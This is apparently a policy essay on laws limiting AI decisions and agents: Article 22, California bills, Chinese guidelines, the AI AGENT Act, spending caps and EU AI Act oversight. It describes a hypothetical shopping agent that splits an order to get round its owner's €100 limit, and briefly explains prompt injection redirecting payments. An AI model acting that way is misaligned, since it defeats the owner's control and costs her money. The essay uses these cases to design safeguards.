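The bill is still worth studying, because it divided a single task between a machine and a person more exactly than SB 947 does. GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) gives the text as the legislature passed it. AI could not do any of five things in connection with psychotherapy without review and approval by a licensed professional:

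- make therapeutic decisions;
- talk with patients in order to diagnose or treat them, unless the tool had federal clearance for that use and complied with federal health privacy law;
- produce diagnoses, assessment results, recommendations or treatment plans;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- carry out triage or screening.

An exception allowed AI to give a patient a standard screening questionnaire, score it by its own rules and send the score to a professional. The AI was not allowed to use the answers or the score to assess the patient's condition or decide how urgently she needed care.

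The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, is scored out of 27, and clinicians often treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of possible depression. Under the bill, software could report that a patient scored 14 but could not tell her that this suggests moderate depression. The bill reserved that step for a person because of its consequences for the patient, not its difficulty, since any computer can compare a score with a published table.

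This had a drawback. Suppose the patient reports thoughts of self-harm at midnight. The software could respond to a serious concern by suggesting that she talk to a professional, but it could not use her answers to move her up the queue. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, warned in August, before the final amendments, of "a clinician bottleneck" at a time when behavioural health workers are scarce. Newsom raised a similar objection in his veto message, which criticised the breadth of the restrictions, including the need for direct approval of routine screening determinations, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

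Part of the idea survived in AB 1979, which Newsom signed. It bars AI from "independently" performing clinical functions that state law reserves to licensed professionals. The word "independently" raises the same question as "solely", and AB 1979 has no equivalent of SB 903's distinction between the score and its meaning.

### A list of acts that nobody may delegate to AI

Article 22 and SB 947 concern decisions that organisations make about other people. People can also delegate their own legal acts to AI agents. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a statutory list of legal acts that people could not delegate to an agent. It presents the list as a reform of EU contract law, together with a "traffic light" scheme for authorising other tasks according to risk.

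The law on human agents offers precedents for reserving some decisions to the person concerned. In Germany, for example, a person can authorise someone else to buy a house for her, but she must marry and make her will in person. These acts change her status or dispose of everything she owns, and they are rare, so doing them herself is not much of a burden. A court may also need to know later what she herself intended. By these criteria, a legislature might also reserve the decisions to guarantee another person's debt or consent to the adoption of a child.

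Irreversibility is a poor criterion by itself, because it would require a person to approve every non-refundable train ticket. *The Interposition Problem*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion platform, reserves irreversible medical decisions for a person, which is reasonable. But it also reserves "binding contractual commitments", which would rule out an agent that books hotels, and irrevocable payments above a threshold that the user chooses. The payment rule in effect gives the agent a standing authority, because the user can raise the threshold whenever she likes.

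A list of decisions reserved for people also needs a sanction for breaches. In contract law, the obvious sanction is to give the act no legal effect. This would protect someone whose AI agent guarantees her cousin's debt without asking her, but it could be unfair to a lender who had no way of knowing that software sent the acceptance. The usual solution is a formal requirement that both sides can see. Under German law, for instance, notice ending an employment contract is void unless it is in writing with a handwritten signature. Electronic form does not count, so a dismissal emailed by an AI agent has no legal effect. But a manager can sign a hundred letters drafted by software without reading any of them, so a signature is poor evidence of who decided on the dismissal.

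### How much involvement takes a decision outside "solely"

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count. The authorities rejected a literal reading of the article, under which any human act, even pressing a key, would be enough. The guidelines are not binding, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

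Some legislators and regulators have since written a test for human involvement into law. Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Merely pressing a key is therefore not enough, but the test leaves "meaningful" open. California's privacy regulator adopted more specific rules in 2025, under which human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves these rules in force for employers that the state's consumer privacy act covers, so those employers may have to meet a stricter standard than SB 947's own.

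A job description can show that a reviewer has authority, and training records can show that they are competent. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether the reviewer actually thought about the case, and experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt that they reliably do.

### One dismissal, three kinds of review

Suppose a warehouse uses software to monitor its staff's work. The software finds 22 unexplained gaps in one picker's scanning over a month, gives her a misconduct score of 91 out of 100 and recommends dismissal. The gaps occurred because her scanner kept losing its connection.

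**A click of approval.** The manager sees a list of 40 names and scores, each with a button, and approves them all in ten minutes, which is 15 seconds per person. The picker loses her job because of a faulty scanner. Under the European guidelines this is a solely automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies. In California it is very probably sole reliance, which is also unlawful. Even if a court thought the click was enough to make it primary reliance, the employer would still be breaking the law because the manager has corroborated nothing.

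**A review of the reasons.** Now the manager opens the picker's file and reads the software's explanation. He checks that the log contains 22 gaps and that company policy treats that many as misconduct, then confirms the dismissal. He has the authority to refuse and has spent ten minutes on the case. In Europe this is a borderline case, because he exercised some judgement but did not look beyond the software's own data. SB 947 appears to allow the dismissal, because the act accepts corroboration from data used to produce the output, which includes the log. But the log is wrong because of a broken scanner, which rechecking the log cannot reveal, so the picker still loses the job.

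The manager treats the score as an allegation and examines the evidence independently. He checks the maintenance records, asks the picker what happened and talks to her supervisor. He learns about the scanner and concludes that the output is misleading, so SB 947 bars the employer from using it. If he had found that she was asleep, he could have made his own decision to dismiss her under either law.

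Under the SCHUFA judgment, a misconduct score supplied by an outside company might itself be the prohibited decision if the employer follows nearly every recommendation, even if a manager conscientiously reviews the reasons in each file. The judgment covers scores that a third party, here the employer, draws on strongly to terminate a contract, which describes a dismissal well. The judgment is less clearly relevant if the employer runs its own software, because the Court was closing a gap in protection that arises when one company produces the score and another acts on it.

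The most useful change a drafter could make would be to specify what the reviewer must look at. A duty to consult at least one source of evidence that the system did not use, and to hear the employee before deciding, would have saved the picker's job. It is also easier to check than a requirement that the review be "meaningful", since an auditor can look in the file for the maintenance record and her answer. The duty would be expensive if it applied to every warning for lateness, so it suits dismissals better than minor discipline.

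### Whether a person decides better

The main objection to reserving decisions for a person is that the person may decide worse. Managers have favourites and bad days, and some are prejudiced. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared New York City judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. It estimated that following the algorithm's risk ranking could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. If results like these carry over to other decisions, a rule that requires human judgement will sometimes harm the people it is meant to protect.

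The evidence is serious, but it comes from a simulation and from a setting with a clear outcome to predict, which a dismissal lacks. The employer has to establish what happened and whether the employee was to blame, and the data may not contain the relevant facts, just as it didn't contain the scanner fault. Software may still be better at treating similar cases alike, and neither Article 22 nor SB 947 stops an employer from using it to question a manager's decision.

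Defenders of reserved decisions also argue that, regardless of how accurate a system is, someone who loses her job or is refused a loan should be able to ask a responsible person for reasons and respond to them. In 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened this right in the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough.

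This argument supports a right to human review after the decision more directly than it supports requiring a person to make every decision. Article 22 already accepts such review in place of a human decision under its contract and consent exceptions. Review is probably enough for a refused phone contract, but it is less satisfactory for a dismissal, because the picker would lose her wages while she waited. People who do not know that software was involved, or cannot afford a dispute, may also never ask for review. The case for requiring a human decision is therefore strongest where the harm begins at once and few people are likely to appeal.

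Accountability also requires a reviewer who is free to disagree. AB 2575, another California bill, would have protected health workers who override clinical software, but Newsom vetoed it. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that it would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards. SB 947 protects employees who assert rights under the act or help to enforce it, but it is unclear whether that includes a manager who refuses to corroborate a score. A dismissed employee gets a notice, a contact and a description of her data, but the act does not oblige the employer to reconsider.

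## Limits on what an AI agent may do without permission

A list of decisions reserved for humans covers only a few acts, such as making a will or dismissing an employee. For other tasks that people delegate to an AI agent, a law can let the agent act within limits. Such a law must specify how the owner grants and withdraws permission, and who pays when the agent exceeds it.

### Three kinds of decision in China's guidelines

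On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and two other Chinese authorities issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives an English translation. Point 6 of the Opinions distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. The agent must stay within the authority the user gave it. Users keep a right to know what the agent does and "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions".

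The Opinions do not assign any particular decision to a class. For the travel agent, comparing flights would presumably be in the third class and paying for one in the second. The first class might include agreeing to share medical records with an insurer. Geopolitechs lists some questions this leaves open, such as whether an agent may delete files, email customers or approve loans.

The user's final authority is also hard to reconcile with the third class. Overruling the agent afterwards does not help if the ticket is non-refundable, and if the user can overrule it beforehand, the agent is not really deciding alone. The two are compatible only if the third class is limited to reversible actions, and it would help to make that limit explicit in later rules.

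### Whether the Chinese guidelines are binding

The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalties, and many of their provisions are tasks for the authorities themselves, such as speeding up research into regulations and refining "supporting policies". The text therefore does not support some secondary reports that describe the Opinions as enforceable from July 2026. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, calls them "implementation guidelines". *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), from the consultancy Trivium China, describes them as high-level opinions that prepare for a policy framework. Legislation on AI was still an item on the State Council's work plan for 2026, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

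The July date probably comes from separate rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised humanlike agents before the deadline, so people could easily have concluded that the rules on agents had come into force. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported that an industry association released a pact the same month on how agents handle personal information, with Baidu among the companies involved. The pact is self-regulation, which the Opinions encourage.

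A Chinese company whose agent exceeds its user's permission may break other laws, but the Opinions create no penalty for it. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named unauthorised actions among the risks behind the document. Under the Opinions, regulators intend to use filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but to rely mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry norms for everyday entertainment and office work. A shopping agent could therefore remain under fairly soft rules even after the supporting policies arrive.

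### Granting and withdrawing authority under the AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Senator Mark Warner, would create binding duties if Congress passed it. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, when it went to the Commerce Committee. The bill is mainly meant to promote competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to give agents chosen by their users access on the same terms as the users themselves. In return for this access, the agents would have duties to their users.

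The June draft calls such a product a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large platform on her behalf. The definition would not cover a travel-booking agent when it books directly with a small hotel, because no large platform is involved.

The U.S. Senate draft requires an agent's authority to have a defined scope but does not limit how wide a scope the user may choose. A user could authorise an agent to manage everything she does on a shopping site. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could set the "authorized scope of delegated access" for particular commercial settings, taking account of privacy, financial security and personal safety. It could use this power to set limits that do not depend on the user's choices, such as barring agents from withdrawing retirement savings.

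Under the draft, the FTC would have 180 days to make rules that let users easily revoke an agent's authority and promptly notify the platform. The standards agency NIST would identify or write standards for digital credentials that are limited in scope and that users can revoke in real time. The platform would check the credential at each request, so an agent with permission only to buy shoes could not change the account's password. The draft does not settle what happens to an order already in progress when the user revokes the agent's authority.

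### Loyalty, records and sub-agents

An agent covered by the draft may not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent at her expense or causes her reasonably foreseeable harm. It also may not act inconsistently with her "directions or reasonable expectations". The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says agents should behave like fiduciaries because they have access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests first.

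Users could not waive these duties by contract or any form of consent. A consent screen at installation therefore would not free a provider from them, although the user could still grant a very wide scope there. Commissions from sellers would remain possible. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* accepts affiliate links as long as the agent does not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's.

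Disloyalty will often be difficult to prove. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that an agent may have to infer what its user wants, and that a plausible but mistaken inference may be hard to distinguish from favouring itself. Suppose the travel agent picks a more expensive hotel that pays its provider a commission. The provider can reply that the agent thought the user cared about the location. One booking cannot show which explanation is right, but a regulator with records of 50,000 bookings could check whether the agent chooses hotels more often when they pay a commission. The draft would suit such an investigation because it holds a provider responsible for "a pattern or practice of violations" by its agents.

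The agent would also have to record its actions in real time and show the records to the user on request. Goodman doubts that reliable records of what an agent did and why are possible yet. Recording why is the difficult part, because a model's written account of its reasoning may not describe what actually produced the action. But the draft requires only records of actions, and any competent payment system can log an amount, a recipient and a time, so the objection does not defeat the duty. A more practical weakness is that the draft does not require a record of the permission in force when the agent acted. Without one, a user can see that the agent spent €90 but cannot show that her limit that day was €50.

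The last duty bars an agent from sub-delegating its authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and any recipient must owe the user the same duties. The restriction covers transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". The phrase "operated by another entity" may apply to the whole list, in which case a provider could divide a task among many of its own sub-agents without asking the user. Congress should fix this, because the risk to the user's money does not depend on which company runs the sub-agents.

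Providers would have to register with the FTC, which would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give them a right to sue.

### Permission graded by risk

Under Hacker and Holweg's traffic-light scheme, the authorisation an agent needs depends on the risk of the task. For the travel agent, a drafter might classify searching for flights as green, which requires no approval. Buying a ticket could be amber, which requires specific permission, and sending a passport scan to an unknown website could be red. The scheme is an academic proposal and has no legal force.

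Colours are easier for users to understand than most permission menus, but a provider that assigns them has a reason to make too many tasks green if it wants its product to feel effortless. A law that adopted the scheme should therefore either set the colours for common tasks or let a regulator correct them. The colour should also depend on more than the type of task, because paying €15 to a railway company the owner uses every week is much less risky than paying €1,500 to a stranger.

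Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Organisations that follow it limit an agent's tools, data access and autonomy before deployment, and decide in advance which steps need human approval. The framework also covers technical controls, such as testing, and information for users. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), a short notice about the Chinese Opinions, contrasts China's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. Singapore lets each organisation set the limits, and each organisation knows its systems best but also gains from giving its agents more freedom.

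### A €300 purchase in four orders

A freelance illustrator gives a shopping agent standing authority to buy office supplies for up to €100 per order. She asks it to restock her printer toner. The agent decides that twelve cartridges at €25 each are the best buy, but the shop's payment page rejects the €300 order because it exceeds her limit. The agent then places four €75 orders of three cartridges each, and all of them go through.

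The user set the spending limit because she wanted to be asked before the agent spent more than that. The agent may not have intended to deceive her. A system that keeps trying until it completes its task may discover that smaller orders get through, even when their total exceeds the limit.

The table shows what happens as she adds further limits. Orders beyond a limit need her approval.

| Limit | Effect on the four €75 orders | What can still go wrong |
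|---|---|---|
| €100 per order | All four go through | The agent can split any purchase |
| Also €150 per day | Two go through today | The other two go through tomorrow |
| Also €200 per calendar month | Two go through this month | The other two go through on the 1st |
| €200 in any 30 days instead | Two go through, and the third needs approval | Each sub-agent may get its own €200 |
| One €200 total for the agent and all its sub-agents | Two go through, and the third needs approval | A fraudulent seller can receive up to €200 |
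| Also approved sellers only | Two go through, and the third needs approval | An approved seller may overcharge, within the total |

A limit on an agent's total spending needs a period, and a rolling period is safer than one that resets on a known date. If the agent spends €150 on 31 May and €150 on 1 June, it stays within a calendar-month limit of €200 while spending €300 in two days.

An agent can multiply its spending allowance by starting sub-agents. If the shopping agent starts four sub-agents and each gets a copy of the €200 limit, they can spend €800 together, and more if they start sub-agents of their own. A sub-agent's allowance should come out of what the agent that started it has left. If an agent has €200 and gives a sub-agent €50, it should have €150 left.

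The totals in the table limit how much the owner can lose, but they don't control who receives the money. A web page can contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The text could direct a €75 payment to a fake supplier without exceeding any of the totals. To prevent this, the owner could approve a list of sellers, or approve only the first payment to each new seller. The second option is less trouble and catches the fake supplier just as well if she checks the name.

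Even with all these limits, the illustrator ends up with six cartridges and a request to approve the rest. That is tolerable for toner but much worse for a journey, where the agent might buy the outward flight and reach the limit before it can buy the return. The limit should therefore apply to all the purchases for one request as a single order, so that she approves or refuses the whole €300 before the agent buys anything.

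The law already limits how people may split transactions. In the United States, it is a crime to break up cash transactions to evade the reports that banks must file on amounts above $10,000. EU procurement law forbids public bodies from splitting a contract in a way that exempts it from the procurement rules, unless they have objective reasons. The American offence depends on the person's purpose, while the European rule depends on the effect of the split. The European approach is better for AI agents because nobody has to prove what the software intended.

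### Writing and enforcing a cap

A cap should count the full amount the owner is committing to pay. A €20-a-month subscription with a 24-month minimum term costs €480, but it would pass a €100 order limit if the system counted only the first instalment. The system also has to set the money aside as soon as the agent places an order. Otherwise, if the agent sent four orders in the same second, the system could check each one against a total that leaves out the other three.

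An instruction to the model to spend no more than €100 is weak protection, because the model may misread it, or text on a hostile web page may cause it to make an exception. It is much safer for the card issuer or the payment software to refuse any transaction that would exceed the limit. If the illustrator uses shopping agents from two companies, each company might be unaware of what the other's agent has spent, but her bank can add up the payments if both agents draw on the same account.

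A legislature would probably be unwise to set the spending limits itself. A limit of €100 per order is high for a student but too low for a restaurant that buys fish every morning. A better rule would require providers to offer limits on totals, periods, recipients and sub-agents, switch them on by default, and enforce them outside the model. If limits are very low, people receive constant requests for approval and tend to stop reading them.

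### Whether the owner is bound

When an AI agent exceeds its authority, the first legal question is whether its owner has to honour the contract. Under long-standing agency law, a human assistant binds his employer if he has actual authority, which depends on what he reasonably understands her to want. An assistant who split the toner order to get around the €100 limit would probably lack actual authority for the whole purchase, even though each order was within the limit, because he would know why she had set it.

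Apparent authority may still bind the employer. It exists if something she said or did leads the seller to reasonably believe that the assistant may act for her. Letting someone use an established customer account can be enough. A private €100 limit does not affect a seller who cannot know about it. The employer would have to pay for the toner and then seek compensation from the assistant.

These rules are harder to apply to AI agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so they cannot be agents in the legal sense. Courts can still borrow reasoning from agency law. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has used it to analyse the problems of AI agents, including hidden information, broad discretion and divided loyalty. He thinks the usual ways of controlling human agents may work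 badly for software. An employer can offer an assistant a bonus or threaten dismissal, but neither motivates an AI agent in the same way. Monitoring is also difficult when the agent acts very quickly and its decisions are hard to interpret. According to Goodman, Kolt concludes that a duty of loyalty would need specific mechanisms in both the design of agents and their regulation.

Human and AI agents differ most in who bears the loss when they exceed their authority. A human agent can owe compensation to his employer or the other party. An AI agent has no money or legal personality, so the owner, the seller or one of the companies behind the agent has to bear the loss.

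### Statutes on automated contracts

Laws that recognise automated contracts mostly address a different problem, that a contract might be invalid because no person took part in making it. The E-SIGN Act requires an electronic agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound" but does not specify when it is. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no individual knew what it was doing. In some cases it also lets a person cancel a mistake she made while dealing with another party's software, but it gives no matching right to someone whose own software makes the mistake.

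The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. The illustrator would therefore be responsible for the four toner orders.

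The model law also bars the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that she did not expect it. This rule would not help the illustrator, because four orders for three cartridges look normal. It would probably help if the agent ordered 1,000 cartridges for a one-bedroom flat. It should also prevent a seller who planted hidden instructions on the page from relying on the resulting order.

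A Singapore case shows why the words "should have known" matter. In 2017 a technical fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led its software to buy ether for some customers at about 250 times the market price. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software had offered that price automatically. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. Most of the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew to decide whether the firm had known about the customers' mistake, and he had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake. Because a programmer writes the software before the trades happen, a buyer will rarely be able to prove such knowledge. It would be easier to show that a seller should have noticed a price 250 times too high.

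### Who bears the loss

EU consumers can generally return goods bought online within 14 days, but the illustrator would normally not have this right because she bought the toner for her freelance business. The right also does not cover flights, or hotel rooms for fixed dates, which are what a travel agent buys.

Payment law is also an imperfect fit. Banks generally have to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but here the customer gave the agent her card details and permission to use them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the existing rules on unauthorised transactions and consumer payments only partial analogies for the conduct of AI agents. It gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than she expected. The firm notes that S. 5051 does not determine when an agent binds its user or how consumers, sellers,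 platforms and providers should share the losses. The June draft would set up a working group on harm from agents' actions caused by fraud, misuse or genuine mistake, but the group's task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, and that part of the draft does not mention consumers.

China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes in September 2026. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, a person harmed by AI must generally prove that the defendant was at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. Courts are to consider the system's autonomy, the precautions taken, and how far each party could foresee and control the risk. The AI system bears no responsibility. The guidance on fault applies to torts and does not determine whether an unwanted contract is binding. It could still matter if the owner sued the provider, since a court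 might ask why an agent with access to a bank card had no limit on total spending.

A reasonable statute would make the owner bear losses from purchases that she authorised and later regretted. The provider would bear losses from purchases beyond her limits, because it can build better controls and spread the cost across its customers. The seller would bear losses if it knew, or should have known, that the agent had gone wrong. The toner purchase falls between the first two cases, since every order was within the limit but she had not agreed to the purchase as a whole. The "reasonable expectations" test in Warner's draft would suggest that the provider should bear the loss. If legislators applied that test to compensation as well as to fines, providers would have a financial reason to close the splitting gap.

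Providers would probably charge more for their agents, or restrict them, if they had to cover such losses. Some customers would also blame the agent for purchases they had wanted at the time. Providers could answer most of those claims if they kept a record of the permission with the record of the purchase.

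## Human supervision duties and whether supervision works

Spending caps and standing authority reduce how often an agent has to ask its owner for permission. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment agents, the AI Act requires a person to supervise the system while it works. Article 14 sets out the provider's duties and Article 26 the deployer's, but these duties do not apply yet. They also don't guarantee that the supervisor will notice mistakes, and experiments suggest that supervisors often miss them.

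### What a provider must build under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. These risks do not include ordinary financial loss, so Article 14 would give little protection to the illustrator with the unwanted toner even if shopping agents were high-risk.

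The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of a recruitment agent, for example, might build in a screen that holds each rejection email until a recruiter confirms it. It might also specify that a recruiter read 30 rejected applications in full every week.

Article 14 then lists what the supervisor must be able to do:

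- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

A recruiter supervising an agent that screens job applicants might need to know that it misreads scanned CVs, and whether a score of 72 is a rank among applicants or the percentage of requirements met. To override the agent, she needs a button that reinstates a rejected candidate. Article 14 only requires the provider to make this oversight possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider does not breach it if she never opens the explanations.

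Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. No other rule in Article 14 requires a fixed number of people to confirm a result before the deployer acts.

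A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests how providers could comply. For most high-risk uses, it recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor confirms or adjusts each dose the system proposes. The guide also recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did, which would let an authority calculate how often the reviewer disagrees with the system.

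### What a deployer must do under Article 26

According to *Article 26*, a European Commission web page with the official text, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions for use. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system as the instructions describe. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

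An employer therefore cannot assign oversight of the recruitment agent to an intern who has no power to reinstate a candidate. But Article 26 does not limit how many applications a recruiter may review in an hour. A court could read "necessary support" to include enough time, though the text does not mention time.

### Whether deployers must use the measures providers design

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design oversight measures but deployers need not implement them. They think the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly cover setting up complex oversight, and that the monitoring duty only requires deployers to observe the system passively and suspend its use when a risk arises. They find this hard to justify because deployers are closest to what the system does in practice.

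The text of the Act gives this argument less support than they suggest. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the human oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. Article 26 also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A freedom to decide how to implement the measures would make little sense if the deployer could ignore them. AESIA also reads Article 14 as requiring the deployer to implement the measures.

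If the instructions tell a recruiter to read every rejected application before the rejection email goes out, an employer that skips this step is probably breaking Article 26. But a vague instruction such as "Ensure appropriate human review" leaves nearly everything to the employer. A provider that wants an easy sale has a reason to write vague instructions, while one worried about liability has a reason to write demanding instructions that it expects nobody to follow.

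The European Commission could reduce this uncertainty through guidelines on some of the deployers' duties, which VDE, a German engineering association, expected it to publish in 2026. A new law could solve the problem with one sentence requiring deployers to implement the specified measures or document an equivalent.

### How well Article 14 suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues also object that Article 14 assumes a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. A recruiter who can reverse a ranking still cannot unsend a rejection email. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures in incidents involving agents, and one category covers errors that were visible but that nobody had a real opportunity to stop. Because an agent works in steps, there could in principle be time to intervene, but in these incidents there was too little.

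*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) also argues that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, while control of agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. This criticism is not entirely fair, because Article 12 separately requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. But Article 14 does not require the system to alert anyone when something goes wrong, so a provider could arguably comply by supplying a good dashboard, even if nobody watches it.

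A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, identifies four components of effective oversight: understanding the system, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. Article 14 covers the first three reasonably well but does not address how quickly a supervisor must be able to act. The European standard on human oversight could address this, but it is still a draft.

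### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias long before there were AI agents. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

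Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped, but the experts still followed wrong suggestions too often for their review to be a reliable safeguard.

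These experiments measure the harm from wrong advice. They do not establish that people do worse overall with an AI system's help, because a good system is right most of the time. However, a supervision duty matters most when the system is wrong.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies shift blame to frontline staff and give governments cover to use flawed algorithms. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. This duty would be much stronger than the one in Article 14, which lets a provider rely on oversight without first running an experiment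 on the people who will do it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, was also sceptical in its 2025 report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It found many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems too optimistic. The report offers analysis and practical recommendations but no new experiment, so it supports the case for designing oversight carefully more than it adds to the measurements above.

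### People supervising agents

Reviewing an agent's work differs from reviewing a single recommendation, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the solutions. Two solutions were correct, two failed a visible check, and two had a silent defect: they passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

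Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing their results from the first half, they fixed 51% of silent defects in the second, up from 28%, though practice may explain part of that improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so a supervisor's assurance that she has checked the work is poor evidence of a good review.

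Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test that the company ran. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, until recently asked users by default to approve each command. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

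Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since an agent that interrupts less often can do more work. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But the decline over a session is hard to explain by low stakes alone, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline also fits the usual account of approval fatigue.

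### Usage data

Anthropic's records of real use also suggest that people tire of approving each step. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, but most requests are probably for safe commands, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. Users' settings are stronger evidence that they tire of approvals. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

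Experienced users of AI agents rely less on approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's stop), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

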